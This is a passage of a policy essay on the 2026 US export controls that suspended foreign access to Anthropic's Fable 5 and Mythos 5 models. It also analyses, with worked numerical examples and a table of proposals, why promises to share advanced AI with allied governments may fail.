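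None of these doubts delayed the order, because Anthropic complied first and negotiated afterwards. A foreign customer might eventually have won the legal argument, but would have had no access to the models in the meantime.

### The reasons given in Washington

Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. An unnamed official told Axios that the department acted after another company reported a way around the safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps in the next few weeks.

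Other explanations for the order followed. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributed the order to concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. These explanations are compatible, but they would have given an ally little indication of what would satisfy the US government.

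Anthropic objected that no developer can build perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government's dispute was mainly with Anthropic, which officials had tried and failed to get to pause the release. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, the original aim was reportedly to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely, not to target Britain or Europe. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government testing before release voluntary and avoided a licensing system, so export law may have been the quickest way to compel the company. If so, allies lost the models as a side effect of a domestic conflict and could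 have done nothing to keep them.

### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore access for Britain, but it got no exemption, and the British public regained Fable 5 when everyone else did. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Prime Minister Keir Starmer was at the G7 summit in France with Trump when the article appeared. The evidence for an outright refusal is this anonymous briefing.

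The EU was also lobbying. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* found no commitment to it from Washington. City AM reported that the administration was more likely to lift the restrictions for every country than only for particular allies.

A practical argument against exempting a whole country was that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell a British user from a Russian one. But the government could have approved named British organisations, such as the AI Security Institute, which had already worked on the model. Ten days after the Telegraph report, it approved named American organisations.

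It's hard to say how much the ban hurt Britain. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. The political reaction was stronger. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, cited the ban as a reason to build "sovereign AI capability". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so much can depend on a single provider.

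The government also faced pressure at home, where more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including staff at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions because defenders needed the models to find and patch flaws. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public weeks earlier.

### The order in which access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these institutions, including large companies and government agencies. All were American, according to Chatham House. Fable 5 stayed barred, so the general public in the US had access to neither model.

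Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. Access therefore depended more on whether a person's employer was foreign than on the person's own nationality. A British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the people defending the British government's networks could not.

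OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners approved by the US government, after a request from the administration. Officials didn't need an export order this time because they had just shown what could happen to a company that refused.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to restore. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA did not have the newer version that existed by then.

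The general-purpose model came back to every country at once, while the more powerful one came back first to selected American organisations. The EU waited about three months from Anthropic's original offer, much longer than the ban lasted, though it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to Washington and how much to Anthropic.

To settle the matter, Anthropic committed to give US officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, tell them about significant failures in its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as an uneasy truce. The settlement is between one company and one government, and gives foreign customers no assurance that their access will continue.

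Washington also left open the possibility of further controls. When he approved the partners in June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an official had said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies which ignored the voluntary process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit who could use their models.

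### What an ally could reasonably conclude

The US government had never promised its allies access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the June order broke no promise to them. Both were private products that a company sold or lent, and no treaty covered them. In 1946, by contrast, Congress cut Britain off despite agreements that Roosevelt had signed. The June order is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States would break a formal commitment to share AGI. It is much better evidence that, without such a commitment, Washington can end an ally's hosted access in an evening and a close relationship may not bring an exemption.

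Private ownership also affected how the ban ended. Anthropic wanted its customers back, had senior staff negotiating in Washington, and could point to angry American users. A government that owned the model wouldn't have needed Lutnick's doubtful legal theory to withdraw it, and no company would have been pressing to restore it. But officials running their own project might never have given foreigners access to such a model.

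Foreigners probably benefited from Anthropic being unable to check nationality. Because the company had to shut out Americans too, the ban immediately hurt American businesses and gave the administration a reason to settle. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a government could cut off foreigners alone with much less political damage, and such a ban might last longer than 18 days.

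Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 7 July that frontier models are useful for advanced research and cybersecurity but make up a small share of the country's demand for AI (MDDI, 2026). It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and planned to work with several providers. That position is sensible while the second-best model can do most jobs, but it would be much less comfortable if only one project had AGI.

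An ally's access can also depend on the company that makes the model. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. A US government promise not to restrict foreign access would not have given the institute access to Anthropic's model.

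By the end of November, British MPs were asking about Anthropic's next model. David Reed, a Conservative, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with the US Anthropic's decision to pause the model's release and proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. In a reply dated 3 December, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore wrote that Britain engages regularly with the United States on AI and that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment. He didn't say whether the two governments had discussed either matter.

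## Whether promises of access can be made to hold

The June order took away access that Washington had never promised to anyone, but a written promise would not necessarily have protected it. Britain had one, and Congress still cut off its access in 1946. Social scientists call this the commitment problem, in which one side must give something up now in return for something the other side may later have good reason not to deliver.

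### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a corporation's legal right to be sued is worth having, because it lets the company borrow money and sign contracts. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain if the prisoner could bind himself to silence. He can't, and even a sincere promise wouldn't help, because both know he'll have little reason to keep quiet once he is free.

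Schelling thought that an agreement no court can enforce often holds because each side expects future deals to be worth more than the gain from cheating once. A promise of AI access would rest mostly on the same expectation. The host state would keep its partners connected because it wanted their money, chips and cooperation the following year as well.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described cases where the prospect of future dealings doesn't help make promises hold. In one, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can trust the other and plan to retaliate if betrayed, because he would be dead.

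His case of a rising power is closer to AGI. A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise its neighbour that it won't use its new strength to demand better terms, but both know it will have every reason to do so next year. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 1 a year, and each values every year at nine-tenths of the year before, so owning it for ever is worth 10. The neighbour would lose 1 by going to war. This year it would win half the time, so fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Next year its chance falls to 10%, so fighting is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and the stronger state can demand everything. Even if the stronger state gave up all of this year's benefit, the neighbour would get only 1. The neighbour therefore does better to fight now, although both would prefer an equal split that lasted.

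Nobody in this example is greedy or deceived. Fearon stressed that the distrust comes from the situation, so a host state's good intentions wouldn't remove it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A partner that joins an AGI project faces a milder version of the problem, because it gives up some of its bargaining power at the start and the host's position improves once the system works. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises a similar worry from the American side, suggesting that very advanced AI might let the leading state break almost any commitment with little penalty, and leaves that problem unsolved.

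### A worked case

The host state keeps its promise of access only while

s + r ≥ w

Here s is the value to the host of partners' continued contributions, r is the penalty for reneging, and w is what the host would gain by withholding the model. The penalty could be compensation, retaliation or a damaged reputation.

Suppose a partner has to join before anyone knows how powerful the model will be. The partner loses 10 by joining, perhaps because it closes its own programme, and its contributions are worth 12 to the host. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

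| Model turns out to be | Probability | Host's gain from withholding (w) | Value of access to partner | If r = 8 | If r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Strong | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | Kept | Broken |
| Overwhelming | 0.3 | 40 | 60 | Broken | Broken |

If the host always kept its word, the partner could expect 2 + 15 + 18 = 35 units of access. With a penalty of 8, the host keeps its promise only when withholding access would gain it 20 or less, which happens 70% of the time. The partner's expected access falls to 2 + 15 = 17 units, and its net gain from joining is 7. With no penalty, the host shares only the modest model, so the partner expects 2 units and has a net loss of 8 from joining.

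Promises of access fail when access is worth most, because a more powerful model increases both what the partner gains from access and what the host gains from withholding it. A promise that is kept 70% of the time therefore delivers less than half the expected value of one that is always kept.

Raising the penalty doesn't always help, either. Any penalty from 3 up to just under 28 gives the partner the same 17 units, because it is large enough to secure access to a strong model but not to an overwhelming one.

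A record of keeping small promises is also weak evidence that a host will keep large ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States make and keep small commitments now so that other governments will trust larger ones later. That seems worth doing, but sharing ten modest models as promised would show only that a host keeps its promises when it gives up little by doing so.

Holding s at 12 is a generous assumption. Partners' contributions would be worth less if AI came to do their engineers' work or if the host built its own chip factories. With a penalty of 8, the promise of a strong model fails once s drops below 7. Chips could also become more valuable as models improved, which would raise s.

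### Treaties, statutes and votes

A treaty adds to the penalty for breaking a promise of access by making the breach public and giving partners a legal claim. A statute can go further and take the decision away from the president. Schelling observed that American negotiators hold a firmer position when legislation limits them and Congress clearly won't change it in time. The same kind of limit would reassure partners, because a commerce secretary couldn't end allied access by letter if ending it required a new act of Congress.

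A host state determined to withhold access would look for exceptions in the agreement. The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement lets each side hold back whatever it considers too risky to share, and few governments would sign an AGI treaty without a similar clause. If the United States were the host, Congress could also override the commitment by passing a later law.

A binding statute can delay the response to a security threat. If testers found that a shared model could help someone design a pathogen, a president who needed a vote in Congress might have to leave it available to partners for weeks. The statute could instead let the president suspend access immediately for 30 days, after which partners would regain it unless Congress voted otherwise.

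Votes in a joint project give partners a say over the rules, but the host can ignore the result because the computers are on its territory. It may not need to ignore the vote if it can win over enough members. Schelling warned that a commitment made to a third party is weaker than it looks, because the other side can offer that party something in exchange for a release. A host that needed two-thirds of the votes could likewise offer trade deals or military bases to the members that most wanted them.

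Members also need to know enough to vote sensibly. Briefing nine governments on a model's most dangerous abilities gives spies nine governments to try.

### Weights and keys in several countries

Giving partners their own copies of the weights comes closest to removing the need for trust, since they can keep running any model they have received. But the host already knows what each new model can do when it decides whether to send it. In the worked example, the host would deliver the modest and strong models and keep the overwhelming one, so a promise to deliver weights is subject to the same inequality as a promise of hosted access.

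Copies also carry the largest security risk of any device here, because of theft and the ease of stripping out safeguards.

Forethought's plan to split the key among the nine founders is a compromise. Cryptographers can make any six shares sufficient with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the value at zero of a randomly chosen curve of degree five, and each founder holds one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely.

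Under this arrangement, the United States could not unlock the file alone, and any four founders could block everyone else. Six founders could also unlock the model without the United States if they had the encrypted file and enough computers. American security officials would probably object to that more than to anything else in the plan.

Split keys protect a stored model much better than a working one, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. If the host's data centre is serving the model, the host could seize the machines and try to copy the weights from memory. Special chips can keep decrypted data sealed off from the data centre's owner, but partners would have to trust the chips' designers, most of whom are American. Split keys also let partners stop the host, but they don't give partners access of their own.

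### Allied control of the chip supply

Partners that supply chips can punish a host for breaking its promises without a court or a treaty, because the host needs them again for each new generation of hardware. Forethought writes that partners could also threaten to close their markets to American AI products, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or sell chip equipment to China instead. It also suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate, since together they would have more to withhold.

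Supplier countries have the most leverage before the host has the chips it needs. A host planning to renege could stockpile chips first. These would soon be outdated, but a two-year lead might be enough. If the host were the United States, it could also threaten the suppliers, since several of them rely on American military protection and Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts.

Forethought's analysis suggests a further weakness in relying on threats to the supply. If American leaders expected AI to matter about as much as electricity, sharing its costs would matter a lot to them. If they expected AI to improve itself explosively, they would give up much more to control it. So the leaders who most wanted to withhold access would be the hardest to move with such threats.

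Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain grouping, could also make it harder for allies to make separate threats against the United States. In November 2026 the United States and a group of partners signed a Pax Silica declaration that creates five working groups to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Coordination may protect the supply chain from China, but an ally that has agreed to coordinate with Washington will find it awkward to use that supply chain as leverage against it. When The National (2026) asked whether the June restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, a State Department representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive".

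Carrying out a chip threat would itself harm security. Cutting off the project's chips would slow its defensive work along with everything else, and selling chips to China would arm a rival that had agreed to none of the safety rules. A host that felt vulnerable would also hurry to build its own chip factories, which would permanently remove the leverage.

### Payment in advance, in stages and in equity

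Whatever a partner receives on signing does not depend on the host's later choices. In the worked case, an immediate payment of 10 would cover the cost of joining. Even with no penalty, the partner would gain 2 instead of losing 8.

The partner can also delay its own side of the bargain. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated, but if they split the money into many small gifts and take turns, neither ever risks more than one gift. If the partner could likewise pay its 10 only when the access arrived, it would net 10 instead of 7 with a penalty of 8, and it would break even with no penalty.

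Exchanging concessions in steps, so that either side can stop if the other breaks the agreement, works much better for money than for research teams, which take years to rebuild. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China, for example, could halt part of its frontier work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke an agreement. Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each of whom would kill the other if he could do so without risking retaliation, shows the limit of this approach. It is safe only if no single step lets one side break the agreement without fear of retaliation, and building AGI might do that.

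Equity in the project can compensate a partner when the host withholds access. If shares gave the partner 20 whenever the host withheld an overwhelming model, the partner would net 13 from joining instead of 7, although the host could tax or freeze the shares.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the speculative idea of a deposit with a neutral party, which would increase the penalty for breaking the promise. The host would need to deposit 20 on top of the existing penalty of 8 to make the promise hold in every case, and joining would then net the partner the full 25. It's hard to imagine a deposit large enough for real AGI. The neutral party would also have to resist pressure from the most powerful state in the world. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, most of it was in their own financial institutions, so where a deposit is held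 matters at least as much as its size.

Money adds the least danger of all the devices. A recipient could still use it to buy chips for a rival project, or take an advance payment and leave.

### Hosted access with agreed grounds for suspension

Hosted access is easy to revoke, so an agreement could allow the host to suspend a model but limit when it may do so. It would list the events that justify a suspension, such as a confirmed theft or a test showing that the model has a particular capability. It would also require the host to show its evidence, set an end date and suspend comparable domestic users. The host could then respond to a genuine emergency without breaking its promise, and partners could more easily recognise a pretext. Suspending domestic users also makes a long ban politically harder to sustain, as happened by accident in June.

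The grounds for reducing or withdrawing access have to be precise. Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement. In 1950 the US agency behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. The plan wasn't convincing because the agency hadn't fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. A promise of "appropriate" access to AI has the same fault. Schelling also thought that threatening small reductions in aid was more believable than threatening a complete cutoff, because a cutoff hurts both sides. A host could close individual accounts or lower a country's usage limits before considering anything more drastic.

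Turning dangers into precise tests is difficult. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such agreements, many of which use test results to decide whether a developer may continue, and found that the science of testing was immature. Rewording a question can change a result significantly, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. A model's failure on a test is more informative than its success, because a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might not help a novice do it either.

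The agreement would therefore have to assign the burden of proof. Requiring the host to prove that a model is dangerous would leave some dangerous models available, but requiring partners to prove that it is safe would let the host suspend access almost whenever it likes.

A host could also quietly degrade the service instead of suspending it. Partners could check for this by running the same tests at home and in the host country, but testing also requires permission. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did. By 11 October it had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course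 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained early access, but that access had depended on a White House preference that changed in about two weeks.

Governments have shown some interest in clearer terms. Leaders discussed the "trusted partners" idea at the G7 summit in June, according to three diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session there on access to frontier models, according to the G7 Research Group. The US administration has since run a "trusted partner" programme for companies that want models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as confusing to outsiders. Such a list can widen access, but applicants who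 don't know the criteria can't tell whether the government has applied them fairly.

Agreed grounds for suspending access create some security risks. Advance notice gives a malicious user time to finish the misuse, and the evidence for a suspension might reveal the flaw that prompted it. The host could give that evidence to a small panel of cleared inspectors from several countries, which would reduce the risk of a leak, but other partners would have to trust the panel.

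### When withholding is right

A host state that shut off a model because it could help people start a pandemic would be protecting its partners as well as itself. Suppose that sharing the overwhelming model in the worked case would give the partner access worth 60 but expose it to harm worth 70, through theft or misuse. The partner should then want the host to break its promise, and a commitment device strong enough to prevent that would be a bad one.

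Wrongly withholding a safe model for a month deprives the host's partners of a month of use. That is a smaller mistake than releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because the host can never get those weights back. No test can yet show that a model is safe, so the host has a reason to be cautious before it has proof of danger, and it usually knows more about the model than its partners do. Temporary withholding can also lead to improvements. The June restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to guardrails meant to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

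This is a convincing case for being able to suspend access quickly, but a much weaker one for letting the host decide alone, because w includes both protection from harm that everyone would share and an advantage over the partner. Either can lead to the same suspension order, and the official who signs it may not separate them. Requiring the host to suspend comparable domestic users too would help, since fear of a pandemic is a reason to stop a laboratory in Boston as well as one in Lyon. Governments would still want exceptions for their own armies and researchers, where the advantage would be greatest.

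### What partners do when they can't rely on access

The main reply to the case for withholding access is that it could increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because partners who cannot rely on sharing have more reason to build their own systems. If several did, more countries would hold dangerous models, and there would be more sites to protect and more pressure to hurry. The host would also lose the contributions that gave it a reason to cooperate.

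Britain's decision to build its own bomb, months after Congress ended the exchange, is the best precedent, though Britain might have built one anyway. The reaction in June to Anthropic halting access to its top models was at least consistent with the argument. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the unequal access. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in reporting the European response. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access risked undercutting the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

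Annoyance does not give a government the means to build a frontier model. Few governments could afford to compete with the leading American companies, and Europe's new laboratory grew out of plans that predate the June order. The reply is therefore strongest for a handful of rich countries acting together. Most others would be more likely to buy from another supplier, such as a Chinese one.

Reliable sharing can also have unwelcome effects. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that states that expect large rewards for slowing their AI programmes may speed them up first to have more to trade. Dennis and colleagues add that some promises may be redundant because companies would sell the promised products abroad anyway.

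A host might do better to promise less. Suppose it offered only an older or narrower version of an overwhelming model. This version would be worth 30 to the partner instead of 60, and withholding it would gain the host 20 instead of 40. With a penalty of 8, the promise would hold in every case. The partner could expect 26 units and would net 16, more than double what it gets from a promise of the best model that the host breaks under pressure. But the partner would have to accept from the start that it would remain behind the host.

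### The four questions, proposal by proposal

The last column gives what the party withdrawing the promise would lose.

| Proposal | What is promised | To whom | Who can withdraw it | What withdrawal would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's AGI programme | Contracts and priority supplies; no shared benefits | American AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Congress and federal agencies | Contract claims; nothing owed to outsiders |
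| Aschenbrenner's inner circle | A part in building superintelligence and some checks on its use | Close democratic allies | The United States | Allied chips, talent and industry |
| Aschenbrenner's wider circle | Unspecified peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack | Countries that give up their own superintelligence projects | The United States | Possible rival projects, a weaker threat as its lead grows |
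| Chips for Peace | A choice of model use, computers, training or cash | Members, especially in the Global South | The richer members that pay | Little, if the recipients have nothing to withhold |
| Belfield's allied partnership | API access or licensed weights, and older chips | Allies, according to their tier | Mainly the United States | Allied money for the next cluster, and possibly chip equipment |
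| Intelsat for AGI | Profits and paid model use; votes and chips for members | Members and countries in good standing | The project's voters, and possibly the United States alone | Allied money, chips and half the computers |
| Open Global Investment | Profits, with no right to use the models | Anyone able to buy shares | The host government or the company's board | Compensation after a seizure, and losses for domestic investors |
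| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to advanced AI, possibly through a shared reserve | Mainly societies that lack it | The Collaborative and its funders | Little from recipients; some members might leave a safety agreement |
| MAGIC | Scientific discoveries, then a share of profits | All members of the treaty | The laboratory, on safety grounds | Support for the worldwide ban on other advanced AI |
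| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Open weights at low risk, licences above that, hosted use at extreme risk | Everyone at first, then qualified firms and paying users | Its board, and EU governments that can amend its rules | Income and members' investment; it can't recall open weights |
| European Future AI Initiative | Open science and help for start-ups | Researchers generally, and European companies | Its governments and private partners | A weaker laboratory; they can't withdraw published work |
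| Windfall Clause | Part of any extremely large profits | Humanity in general | The company that signed | Reputation, and damages if a court enforces the pledge |
| Sanders's public fund | Payments and services funded by half the stock of large AI companies | American residents | Congress | Anger from voters who can see their payments fall |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | A small financial stake, perhaps in children's accounts | The US government, and possibly American children | Congress, by redirecting the income | Some public anger, but little money per person |
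| Schneier and Sanders's public utility | Use of public models at regulated prices | People across the United States | Congress and the utility's operators | Anger from users, and lost revenue |
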